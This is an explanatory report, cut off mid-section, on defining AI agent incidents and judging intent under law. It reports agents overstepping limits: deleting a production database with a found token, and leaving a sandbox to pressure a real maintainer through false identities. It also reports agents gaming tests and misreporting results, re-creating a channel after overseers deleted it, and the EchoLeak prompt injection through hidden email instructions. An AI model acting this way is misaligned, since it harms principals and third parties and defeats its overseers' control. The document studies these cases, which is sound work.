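# AI agent incidents without malicious intent: how to define them and how to respond

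## What counts as an AI agent incident

An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies and private users have agents write software, compile research reports and buy things online. An agent's mistakes take effect at once because it can send the email, run the command or make the payment itself, whereas a chatbot's bad advice does damage only if somebody acts on it. An incident is an event in which the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a small case from 2024 in which a user gave an agent remote access to a computer, and the agent made unintended changes to the system that left the computer unusable. In many incidents, including this one, nobody involved wanted the harm.

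### From a request to an action

The language model at the core of an agent produces only text. Ordinary program code around it, called the scaffolding, turns some of that text into action. Suppose an office manager asks an agent to reorder printer paper. The scaffolding combines the request with the agent's standing instructions and a description of the available tools, then passes this text to the model. The model writes some reasoning about what to do next (its chain of thought, which may not reflect what drives the action) and then a tool call, a short piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and its inputs. In this case, the call might tell a search tool to look for A4 paper in the supplier's catalogue. Other tools might give the agent access to a browser, a programming environment or a bank account. The scaffolding sends the call to the tool and adds the result to the text,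 and the model writes the next step. This loop repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or something stops it. A deployer can require a person to approve a step, but the loop can also run without approval.

An agent can receive instructions from several sources. The developer writes a system prompt, which describes how the model should behave and by default accompanies every use of the agent through the developer's own interface. The user writes the request. The agent also reads material it finds while working, such as web pages, emails, error messages and tool manuals. All of this reaches the model as text, and the format doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the user's instructions but treat those in an email only as information. Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024 that models should rank their inputs, with the system prompt above both the user's request and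 anything a tool returns. Such a ranking can fail. Ezell and colleagues give the example of a car dealership's agent whose system prompt tells it to act as a salesman, but which may still research an unrelated question because a user asked.

A tool call has an effect only if the agent holds the necessary permission, such as a password, an access token or a logged-in session. An agent's reach is the systems, data and people that its permissions let it affect, while its scope is the actions, systems and data that its task authorises. Reach and scope rarely match. The office manager authorised one order of paper, but the agent can buy anything in the shop with the saved company card. Ezell and colleagues list excessive tool access, where an agent has more tools than its task needs, among the conditions that contribute to incidents. Overreach, which is action beyond the scope the principal set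 or would have accepted, is possible only where reach exceeds scope.

The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, here the office manager's employer. The other parties are the developer, who builds the model; the deployer, who puts the agent into service; the user, who gives it the task; and third parties, whom the agent affects without their agreement. One company can hold several of these roles. The EU AI Act, whose definitions appear on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, divides the roles slightly differently. A "provider" develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority. A start-up that rents a model and sells an agent built on it is therefore normally the provider of that agent. Somebody who runs the agent at home for private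 purposes is not a deployer.

### Incidents, near misses and their neighbours

Much of the official vocabulary goes back to the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) sets out the OECD's definitions, which follow a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and legal instruments. An AI incident has led to harm, while an AI hazard could plausibly lead to an incident. Hazards include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, by luck or because a safeguard held. They also include standing conditions in which nothing has happened yet. For example, an access token with unrestricted permissions is a hazard as soon as someone puts it in a file that an agent can open, but it becomes part of a near miss or an incident only when an agent uses it.

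The word "misuse" is confusing because it can mean misuse *of* an agent or misuse *by* an agent. In the first case, a person uses the agent to cause harm, for instance to write emails that trick people into giving up their passwords, and the agent may be doing exactly what the user asked. In the second, the agent uses a legitimate tool or permission in a way its principal did not want, even if nobody asked for anything harmful.

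An attack through planted instructions can look just like misuse by an agent. EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers reported in 2025 and Microsoft has since fixed, worked through an email with hidden instructions. Copilot had access to the inbox, the hidden text entered the model's input, and the model could then disclose confidential data without the user clicking on anything. In such an attack, the agent acts against its principal's wishes, using a permission it legitimately holds. An investigator who saw only the final action could not tell the attack from a mistake by the agent. They would need to find the outsider's malicious text earlier in the log.

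An ordinary software fault occurs when a program departs from its specification, and an engineer can usually reproduce it by repeating the input. In an agent incident, every component may have worked as specified. For example, a delete command may have deleted exactly what the agent specified. The two categories can overlap because scaffolding is itself ordinary software. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to correct a bug because the scaffolding does not show it all the error messages. If that agent then damaged something, the event would be both a software fault and an agent incident.

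### The official definitions compared

Legislators have chosen narrower terms than the OECD. The AI Act defines a "serious incident". California's SB 53 defines a "critical safety incident" for frontier models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (text in AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). An earlier version of New York's law set its own threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). The amended version repeats California's definition instead (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). The law's reporting rules take effect on January 1, 2027 (New York State Senate, *Section 1422*, 2026).

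| Definition | What must have happened |
|---|---|
| AI incident (OECD, in Perset and Aranda) | The development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to harm to health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violation of human rights or of legal duties that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; or harm to property, communities or the environment |
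| Serious incident (EU AI Act, Article 3(49)) | An incident or malfunctioning of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; infringement of EU-law duties that protect fundamental rights; or serious harm to property or the environment |
| Critical safety incident (SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act) | Unauthorised access to, modification of or removal of a frontier model's weights results in death or bodily injury; a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm; loss of control of the model causes death or bodily injury; or the model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk |
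| Incident (Ezell and colleagues) | An event that involves the use of an AI agent directly or indirectly causes harm |

Nearly every definition in the table depends on harm, but the amount required varies greatly. The OECD sets no minimum amount of harm for an ordinary incident. Perset and Aranda count financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation as harm to property, so an agent that books a non-refundable flight to the wrong city has caused an incident. They reserve "serious AI incident" for more severe harm and "AI disaster" for events that disrupt the functioning of a community or a society.

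The AI Act covers only serious incidents. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) proposes treating property damage as serious when the property can no longer serve its intended purpose, and adds that the damage should in any case exceed 5% of the purchase price. The 5% threshold fits a machine better than a customer list, which has no purchase price. The draft also considers whether the owner can restore the property and how the damage affects people's livelihoods. Both of these criteria also apply to data.

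California's thresholds are far higher than both. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If a company lost $900 million to a runaway agent and nobody was hurt, the loss would not be a critical safety incident on that ground. However, the statute's clause on deceiving the developer is the only one in the table that requires no actual harm.

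The definitions from the OECD and from Ezell and colleagues are the least restrictive about the cause of the harm. Both accept indirect causation, and the OECD paper expressly includes interactions between several AI systems, including agentic ones. The AI Act also accepts indirect causation. The test in the European Commission's draft is whether the harm in its concrete form would have occurred without the incident or malfunction, and one example is a faulty image analysis that leads a physician to choose the wrong treatment. But the draft limits causation to cases in which people use the system for its intended purpose or misuse it in a reasonably foreseeable way, and it excludes harm due to "unexpected errors by the system-users".

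That exclusion could remove many agent incidents. Suppose a user leaves a powerful access token where the agent can find it, and the agent uses it to delete something. The draft's wording does not settle whether this is an unexpected user error. A provider would say it is. An injured customer would answer that careless handling of tokens is among the most foreseeable kinds of human behaviour, and the Act's definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse does refer to "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour".

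SB 53 is the most specific about causes. It limits catastrophic risks to those in which a model gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. A frontier model that caused two billion dollars in losses through a simple bookkeeping error would seem to fall outside this list.

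The broader definitions mostly ignore intent, so an event can count as an incident even if nobody meant it to happen. The OECD includes "intentional or unintentional misuse" in its definition of use. The AI Act's definition does not depend on anyone's state of mind, and Ezell and colleagues include both attacks through planted instructions and honest mistakes. The drawback is that a bare count of incidents combines accidents with crimes. Databases that record intent add it afterwards as a label. Sidhu and colleagues describe one such scheme, the causal taxonomy of the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts cases by the entity that caused them, intentionality and timing.

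California and New York are the exceptions, because their statutes include intent indirectly. Theft and murder require a certain state of mind in a human, and the statutes do not explain how to apply that requirement to a machine's conduct. The deception clause requires that the model use deceptive techniques "to subvert" controls, which seems to imply a purpose. The natural way to apply such a clause is through functional intent, meaning a goal that an investigator attributes to an agent because it explains and predicts the agent's behaviour, without claiming that the agent is conscious. An agent that wrecks a system by mistake and conceals nothing does not meet the deception clause.

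Security catalogues describe the same events as threats, before they happen. *Unintended Action by a Model-Based Agent* is an entry in the threat catalogue of FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance. It describes an agent with authority over tools that takes an action that is "harmful, incorrect, or not aligned with the user's true intent", either because the model misinterprets an ambiguous prompt or because an adversary manipulates it. Grouping mistakes with attacks makes sense for an engineer, because least privilege (giving a tool only the permissions it needs) limits the damage in both cases, but it makes less sense for anyone who has to assign blame.

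FINOS also links its entry to other catalogues, whose names for the problem suggest different parties are at fault. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists it as "Excessive Agency" in its Top 10 for language-model applications, which suggests the fault lies with whoever gave the agent too much power. Google's security framework for AI, SAIF, uses "Rogue Actions", which suggests the fault lies with the agent.

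### Three events put to the test

Actual cases show the differences most clearly. In one, a coding agent deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a software company for rental businesses, causing a 30-hour outage. In another, an agent sends a false tip about a homicide, but a spam filter stops it. In a third, someone stops an agent halfway through deleting data that its principal wanted to keep. The AI Incident Database, a public collection, covers any "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system is implicated, as quoted by Sidhu and colleagues.

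| Definition | Database wiped | False tip stopped | Deletion halted halfway |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD | Incident | Hazard (near miss) | Incident for the lost data, near miss for the rest |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident only if the harm to property is serious | No | Only if the lost part alone amounts to serious harm |
| SB 53 and amended RAISE Act | No | No | No |
| Ezell and colleagues | Incident | Hazard | Incident for the lost data, hazard for the rest |
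| AI Incident Database | Yes | Yes, as near harm | Yes |

The wiped database is an easy case under the OECD's definition. The entry in the OECD's public monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, classifies it as an incident because the loss of reservations and customer records was actual rather than potential harm. An AI system wrote that explanation, and the monitor's contents are not the OECD's official view, but the reasoning follows the definition closely.

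Under the EU AI Act, whether the event counts as an incident depends on how serious and permanent the loss was. Even if it clearly counts, nobody might have to report it, because Article 73 puts the duty to report on providers of high-risk systems. These include systems used for recruitment and credit scoring, but are unlikely to include a general coding agent. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not cover the event, because nobody was killed or injured and the damage was far below a billion dollars.

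The false tip did no known harm. If it had arrived, it could have damaged an innocent person's reputation. The OECD counts such damage as a breach of fundamental rights, so the tip clearly fits its definition of a hazard. The European Commission's draft gives "unexpected system behaviour" as an example of an incident or malfunction, but an event is serious only if one of the listed harms occurs, and the Act requires reports only of serious incidents. The deception clause in SB 53 does not cover the tip either, because it concerns deception of the developer, and a false tip misleads its recipient.

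The halted deletion is hard to classify because it involves both harm and a near miss. The data the agent had already deleted counts as harm if the owner cannot get it back, and the data it had not yet reached counts as a near miss. Even if a backup restores everything within an hour, the owner has lost that hour, which makes the deletion an incident under the OECD definition because it sets no minimum level of harm. Sidhu and colleagues list the boundary between a realised incident and a near miss among the field's open problems. SB 53 would not apply even if the agent had ignored several orders to stop, because it covers loss of control only when it causes death or bodily injury, and evasion of a user's control only on a catastrophic scale.

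The stopped tip and the wiped database had different outcomes mainly because of the safeguards around the agents. Both agents took an action that their principals would not have approved, but a spam filter blocked the tip, while nothing comparable protected the data. A record that contains only realised harm therefore reflects both how agents behave and how well their surroundings contain them. If a company improves its filters, its incident count falls, although its agent may be sending as many false tips as before. The next company to deploy the same agent without the filter would get no warning of this from the record.

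Ezell and colleagues describe how formal systems in aviation, healthcare and heavy industry record near misses as well as accidents, so that investigators can find root causes and patterns. Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted equivalent for AI. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on news articles, which favour visible harm and rarely cover a near miss such as a blocked email. Automated monitoring does not fill this gap. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Near misses usually have no victim who could report them, so the share that goes unnoticed is probably larger.

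There is still a reasonable case for keeping near misses out of the legal definitions, but it applies mainly to compulsory reports to an authority, and much less to near misses that a deployer logs for its own use or shares voluntarily. In its draft, the European Commission defends the focus on serious incidents as a filter that spares authorities a flow of reports requiring no action. The concern is greater with agents because they can take a great many steps, and almost any blocked command could be described as an event that might "plausibly" have led to harm. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine case studies from safety-critical industries, discusses both mandatory thresholds and voluntary reporting channels. Near misses fit more naturally into the voluntary channels.

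## What "no malicious intent" means, and whose intent it is

When a company announces that its AI agent did damage without malicious intent, it usually means that its own staff intended no harm. But the question of intent applies separately to the user, the deployer, the developer, any outsider and the agent, and the answer can differ for each. An attack through EchoLeak would have had a malicious outsider behind it, even though neither the user nor Microsoft wanted it. In the PocketOS deletion, nobody wanted the data gone. Brinsa (2026), in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, describes how the company's coding agent ran into a credential problem in a test environment, found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the production database, although PocketOS had given it explicit safety rules. The agent's actions still look purposeful, because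 it searched for a way around an obstacle and used what it found.

*Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) takes up what the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch call a "hard AI crime", in which an algorithm does something that would be a crime if a human did it with the necessary intent, although nobody instructed or designed it to. If someone builds an agent as a tool for fraud, the intent is that person's. In a hard AI crime, all the people involved can truthfully deny any bad intent, and it is unclear whether the agent had anything that deserves to be called intent.

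The answer affects the repair as well as the blame. An agent that deletes the wrong volume because it confused two names needs a better check on names, but an agent that looks for a way around every obstacle will probably find another route after someone closes the first.

### From purpose down to honest mistake

The Model Penal Code, a template for criminal statutes that many US states have adapted, replaces the word "malicious" with four defined states of mind. Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* explains that the Code recommends that legislatures drop terms like "maliciously" because they have no fixed meaning. UMKC School of Law's *Model Penal Code* reproduces the four definitions, which are, from most to least culpable, purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. An innocent mistake does not amount even to negligence. The Code treats a mistake of fact as a defence if it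 rules out the state of mind that the offence requires.

Suppose a company asks an agent to free up storage space, and the agent deletes customer records. The same loss could involve any level of intent.

| Rung | What the Code requires | How the agent came to delete the records |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the actor's "conscious object" | A storage report shows an error as long as the records exist, and the agent deletes them to clear the error |
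| Knowledge | The actor is aware that the result is "practically certain" | The agent lists the contents of a disk, which include the only copy of the records, and wipes the disk to gain space |
| Recklessness | The actor consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, in a gross departure from law-abiding conduct | The agent reads a warning that the disk may hold live data and wipes it without looking |
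| Negligence | The actor should be aware of such a risk, and the failure to notice it is a gross departure from reasonable care | The agent takes "old" in the disk's name to mean disused and never checks |
| Innocent mistake | A mistake of fact rules out all four states of mind | The agent checks, but a faulty inventory tool lists the disk as empty |

The PocketOS deletion probably comes closest to recklessness, since the agent had been given written rules against such steps and took one anyway. Brinsa reports that the agent later wrote a confession listing the principles it had violated. The confession is weak evidence of what influenced the deletion, because a model can write a fluent account of its failings once it can see the damage.

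The Code applies its terms to each element of an offence separately, which is useful when assessing agents. An agent may know that it is leaving its scope but be only negligent about the harm that follows. The terms also apply to the people involved. In a single event, the agent might be reckless, the employee who left a powerful token in a file might be negligent, and the user might only be mistaken about what the agent could reach.

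A deployer can even stand on a higher rung than any single run of its agent. Ashton points out that automation turns small risks into large ones. If each task carries an independent 0.5% chance of destroying records, the chance of at least one loss in *n* tasks is 1 − 0.995^*n*, which comes to about 99.3% for a thousand tasks. Each run takes a small risk, but a deployer who knows the rate can be practically certain that somebody will lose data. (Whether a court would treat this kind of statistical certainty as knowledge of a particular customer's loss is another matter.)

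The Code's definitions are hard to apply to AI agents because they refer to mental states. The meaning of "conscious object" and "aware" is clear for a warehouse worker but disputed for a language model. Even negligence, which requires no awareness, needs a standard of comparison, and Ashton leaves open whether that should be a reasonable human or a reasonable algorithm. Whether these definitions apply to agents therefore depends on whether agents can have intentions.

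### Only human choices count

The law professors Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, think present-day agents cannot, at least not in the way humans do. Their argument has five steps:

1. Many areas of law, including criminal law and the law of free speech, make liability depend on what the actor intended.
2. AI programs lack intentions of the human kind.
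3. If liability required the program's own intention, people could escape it by having a program do the act.
4. The law looks into people's minds mainly to protect their liberty and to avoid frightening them away from lawful conduct. Programs have no liberty to protect, and the threat of a lawsuit does not silence them.
5. Programs act on behalf of people and companies that chose to design, train or use them.

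They conclude that the law should hold those people to objective standards, such as reasonable care or strict liability (liability without proof of fault). Nobody should get a lighter duty of care by replacing a human agent with an artificial one.

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, made this point more bluntly in Austin in September 2026. According to Reuters' *FTC chair suggests AI developers should be liable for conduct of agents*, he promised to keep resisting "this anthropomorphizing of these tools" for as long as he is chair. He argued that when a tool carries out a person's order, nobody worries about the tool. He added that when companies had described systems as beyond human control, reviews of the audit trails found that the systems had followed their instructions.

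Ayres and Balkin don't need this last claim, which is the weakest part of Ferguson's case. The PocketOS agent broke its written instructions, although Brinsa notes that it never exceeded its access. An agent can also follow an instruction to reach a goal but take steps that no instruction mentions.

The better objection is that there may be no human choice at the decisive point. Ashton recounts *Quoine v B2C2*, a Singapore case about trades between automated programs on a cryptocurrency exchange at roughly 250 times the market rate. One program contained a fallback price that its programmer had set nine months earlier. The court asked what the programmer had known and intended when writing the program, which made sense because the program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always gave the same output. But a language-model agent generates its steps as it runs, and no programmer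 specified in advance that the PocketOS agent should use that token on that volume.

Ayres and Balkin can reply that it is enough for somebody to have chosen to run the risk, even if nobody chose the step itself. They compare this to an employer answering for what an employee does on the job. The reply works as long as whoever chose to run the risk can be found. In an abstract that appears in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan warns that agents sometimes act with no identifiable human in the responsible role. This is a serious gap in enforcement, but it doesn't show that agents have intentions, and Rajagopalan argues that making agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient to close the gap.

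Ayres and Balkin also propose that the law presume, where necessary, that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This presumption may do no harm as a way to make somebody liable, but it is less convincing as a way to understand an incident because it erases differences in intent. An agent that deleted records because it carelessly misread "old" would count as intending the loss just as much as one that deleted them to clear an error. According to Ashton, English law adopted a similar rule in *DPP v Smith* (1961), which treated the natural consequences of an act as intended, but soon abandoned it because it blurred the line between murder and manslaughter.

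### Intent as a claim one can test

The rival view begins with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". Someone who takes this stance towards a system assumes that it has certain beliefs and goals, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those goals, given those beliefs. People do this with chess computers. They expect the computer to protect its queen, and they are usually right, although they know nothing about its circuits. Dennett thought that if such predictions reliably succeed, we need no further fact to say that the system has beliefs and goals.

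When we say a system has a goal, we are making a claim about how it behaves, including how it would behave if circumstances changed. Such a claim can be true or false of a machine, whether or not the machine is conscious. So we can define and test an agent's intent in this functional sense.

Ashton has done much of the defining, on the basis of English and American criminal law. He takes it that intent does not require a human brain, and he points to crows that bend wire into hooks and to companies that commit offences. On his definition, an agent directly intends a result by an action if it meets four conditions:

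1. It could have acted otherwise.
2. It can observe or infer the result.
3. By its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
4. It aims at the result, or, by its own estimate, some other available action was less likely to cause it.

An agent can intend a result even if that result is unlikely. For example, an assassin who takes a very long shot and hits the target still intended to hit it. An agent whose attempt fails also had the same intent as one whose attempt succeeds.

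Under this definition, an agent that intends a final result also intends every intermediate result it must bring about to get there. Ashton takes this from a 1960 English case in which a man bribed a mayor in order to expose corruption. The court held that he still intended to corrupt a public official.

Oblique intent covers side effects that the agent does not aim at but considers almost certain. Ashton's example is a fraudster who plants an unreliable bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. The bomb explodes with probability *p*, so P(deaths | bomb planted) = *p*, which may be small. But P(deaths | aircraft explodes) is practically 1, and the fraudster wants the explosion, so he obliquely intends the deaths. In the same way, an agent that wipes a disk can't be excused on the grounds that its command works only one time in three, because the records on the disk are gone if the wipe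 works.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a narrower formal definition. Like Ashton's, it relies on the agent's own model of the world, and the two share much else, but it excludes side effects because the agent does not desire them. Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), argues that a narrow definition lets unacceptable outcomes pass as unintended side effects. The wider definition seems better for incidents, because the damage agents do rarely serves their goals, and a definition without side effects would miss most of the damage that matters.

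Ashton's fourth condition has the opposite problem. An agent that books a delivery van slightly raises the chance of a road accident, and it could have chosen not to book one. Read literally, the condition implies that the agent intends the accident. Ashton defends the condition as reflecting how courts treat someone who fires a loaded gun at another person's head, but that is very likely to cause injury, whereas booking a van is very unlikely to. The condition needs some probability threshold to keep recklessness distinct from intent.

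A more basic objection is that investigators can't directly read a language model's "own estimate". Ashton expected that courts could look inside an algorithm and see what it predicted, although he noted that some game-playing programs make no explicit predictions. A language model does produce a chain of thought, but it writes this in the style of the human text it learned from. If an investigator finds "the user won't like this" there, that sentence may have caused the agent's next step, or it may only be the kind of thing people write in such situations.

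The best reply is to test the agent's behaviour instead of relying on its words. Ashton describes definitions, by Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues and by Halpern, under which an agent intends an outcome, roughly, if its best course of action would change once that outcome became unobtainable. Investigators can test for this by resampling, which means running the agent many times from the same point with one fact changed. If it still wipes the disk when wiping would free no space, it was not trying to gain space. Such tests are laborious and may give mixed results, but they can show that a claim of intent is wrong, so the claim is more than a figure of speech.

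Attributing functional intent to an agent doesn't require treating it as a person. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose factors for deciding when the law should treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. The law firm Jones Walker summarises their view as separating who counts as a legal person from how the law assigns intent, which "can operate without status".

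### Describing only the behaviour

Some critics prefer not to speak of an agent's intent in any sense. Brinsa complains that verbs like "decide" and "refuse" make software sound like an employee who ignored company policy. The records contain commands, permissions and instructions, and a mental verb adds a guess to them. By portraying the machine as wilful, the guess also tends to draw attention away from the people who connected it to the database. On this view, an investigator should write only that the agent issued a delete command, with a token that allowed deletion, on a platform that did not require confirmation.

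Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, makes a similar point in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she says of agents that attacked real targets during security tests. She connects such cases to reward hacking, an old problem in which a system achieves its goal by a shortcut its designers never wanted. Calling this "going rogue" risks obscuring the human decisions that made it possible. In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) uses the term "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in an unwelcome way rather than a rebellion.

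A list of an agent's actions is very little help in predicting what it will do next. Scientific American describes how OpenAI's agents, in the weeks around their breach of the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, used an internal software store as a message board. OpenAI rebuilt the system, revoked the credentials and deleted the board, but the agents re-created it by another method. Someone who had attributed to the agents the goal of sharing information would have looked for another channel after the deletion, while a record of their actions alone would have suggested that the matter was over. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, a group that studies scheming by AI models, also sees agents from several developers repeatedly choosing routes their operators had not authorised when those routes look useful.

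A behaviourist can describe this regularity without mentioning goals, by writing that "when an authorised route fails, these agents often take an unauthorised one". This means nearly the same as a claim of functional intent, so the dispute is then about style. The two approaches still differ over a single run that nobody can repeat. In that case a goal is one of several possible explanations, and it is safer to report only what the agent did. When there are many runs, or the agent adapts each time somebody blocks it, refusing to name the goal leaves out the most useful part of the evidence.

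### Knowing overreach is not yet malice

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has gathered the largest part of that evidence in one place. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* (2026) lists 44 cases in which agents took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. (METR's "incidents" need not have caused harm, so by the OECD's definitions many would be hazards at most.) The cases come from three kinds of source:

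- 18 arose in METR's own tests of what models can do.
- 24 come from public documents, which METR had a language-model agent search. Of these, 21 appeared in the system cards that Anthropic publishes with its models, and three in an OpenAI blog post. METR believes that most of the 24 happened in real use.
- Two came anonymously from companies that took part in METR's risk assessment of February and March 2026.

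METR scores each case on two scales. Overreach measures how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception measures what it did to avoid detection or hide its actions. Each scale has four tiers, defined by the oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. The lowest tier covers conduct within the bounds of the task, and the highest covers resisting an active human investigation or an attempt to shut the agent down. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 then places each case within its tier.

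METR found elements of both overreach and deception in 25 of the 44 cases. In five, the agent took active steps that could have fooled the user even on a closer look. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught all of the cases.

These counts show that such conduct happens, but not how often. METR chose its 18 test cases from more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating, picking those it found most interesting in a quick review. Anthropic's large share of the public cases may mean only that it publishes more. METR had little information about many of the public cases, which is a serious limitation because the scale depends on what an agent did "knowingly". The grader also belongs to the same family as the models in at least 21 of the cases. METR adds that companies may have missed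 or withheld much worse events.

Even taken at face value, the catalogue does not describe malicious agents. "Knowingly" here means that the agent knew it was acting against the user's wishes, whereas malice is the intent to harm or wrong somebody. Suppose a user asks an agent to make a program pass its tests without changing the tests, and the agent changes them. It knowingly disobeys the instruction, but its aim is a passing result. It may be reckless, negligent or neither with respect to the harm that a faulty program might later do. Similarly, an electrician who enters a locked study against the owner's wishes to reach the fuse box knows that he is overstepping, but he does not intend to injure the owner.

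Concealment is harder to excuse. If the agent then reports that the program passed honestly, the user's false belief is a step towards the agent's success, so by Ashton's rule about means the agent intends that belief. Deceiving people usually wrongs them. But tests should be able to distinguish an agent that deceives because deception works from one that deceives in order to wrong people. When honesty would get the same result just as easily, the first should stop deceiving and the second should continue. Nothing in METR's summary suggests the second kind of agent. This is only mildly reassuring, because deception would work at many points in a long and difficult task.

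### A real maintainer and an invented crowd

These distinctions are all hard to apply to a case reported by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. To measure the models' full capabilities, it gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In 10 of the runs, between July 25 and 28, an agent acted on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

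In the most serious sequence, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several false identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the contribution, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered returning under a new name. The maintainer rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm, so the event is mainly a near miss in the OECD's terms, although AISI calls it an incident.

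Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models did so in none of their combined 44. But AISI stresses that the 19 actions were not separate incidents and that most belonged to a single sustained effort by one agent. Later agents also found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. The runs were therefore not independent, and one in five is not a reliable estimate for other settings.

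None of the people involved had malicious intent. AISI wanted a measurement, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted its model to deceive strangers. AISI writes that the agent "was never instructed to deceive" and that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. Nobody had told the agent to avoid real people, because AISI had not thought this necessary for models with alignment training (training meant to make a model act as its developers and users want).

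AISI found part of the explanation in its own set-up. In a number of runs, a faulty task prompt led the agent to conclude, wrongly, that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended scope. But in some runs the agent went beyond that scope even though it had what it needed to solve the task as intended. This counts against Ferguson's picture of a tool that does what it is told, and it fits Hobbhahn's description better than Mitchell's. It also meets Ashton's first condition, since the agent had alternatives.

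On a functional reading, the deception was purposeful. The false identities made sense only as a way to convince the maintainer of support that did not exist, so that he would approve the code. Whether this amounts to malice depends partly on whether it is enough to intend a wrong as a means to something else. If malice requires that the wrong be the ultimate aim, AISI's account contains no evidence of it. But people do not judge a hired killer less harshly because his ultimate aim is the fee, which suggests that intending the wrong as a means can be enough.

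The answer depends even more on who or what the agent thought the maintainer was. AISI calls the evidence so far mixed and cannot yet say when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it believed it was in a fictional test. If the agent thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise, it made a mistake of fact, and on the Code's approach that mistake would rule out any purpose to deceive a real person. If it saw a high probability that he was real and went ahead, the Code would treat that as knowledge, unless it actually believed he was not. If it saw a smaller but still substantial chance and ignored it, that would be recklessness. The recorded actions look the same in all three cases. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler points out that AISI had only summaries of the agent's reasoning, supplied by the model's provider, which AISI cautions may be less faithful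 than the original. The firm adds that even a clear answer about what the agent understood would not by itself settle whether its conduct met any legal standard of intent.

The staff who ran the test are easier to classify. AISI acknowledges that it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran, and that it did not revisit an old judgement about internet access quickly enough as the models improved. If any of the Code's levels of fault applies, it is negligence, but that requires a gross departure from reasonable care, and such configurations had been common in the field. Specialists disagree about how bad the lapse was. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that "you just don't test without monitoring". Hobbhahn agreed that the monitoring should have been there from the start, but called the experiment "good science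 and reasonable practice".

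## Ambiguous and incomplete instructions

AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, because it assumed they would. Every instruction depends on assumptions like this one. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that an instruction could guarantee the result a user wants only if it listed every relevant rule, constraint and expectation. Nobody writes such instructions, and writing one would usually take longer than doing the task. A human assistant fills the gaps with ordinary knowledge of offices, property and other people. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about all of these, but agents do not reliably apply that knowledge.

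Instructions to agents fail in four main ways: they can describe two different tasks, they leave out a limit that everyone would assume, they conflict with other instructions, or they are no longer in the agent's context.

### Four faults, with an example of each

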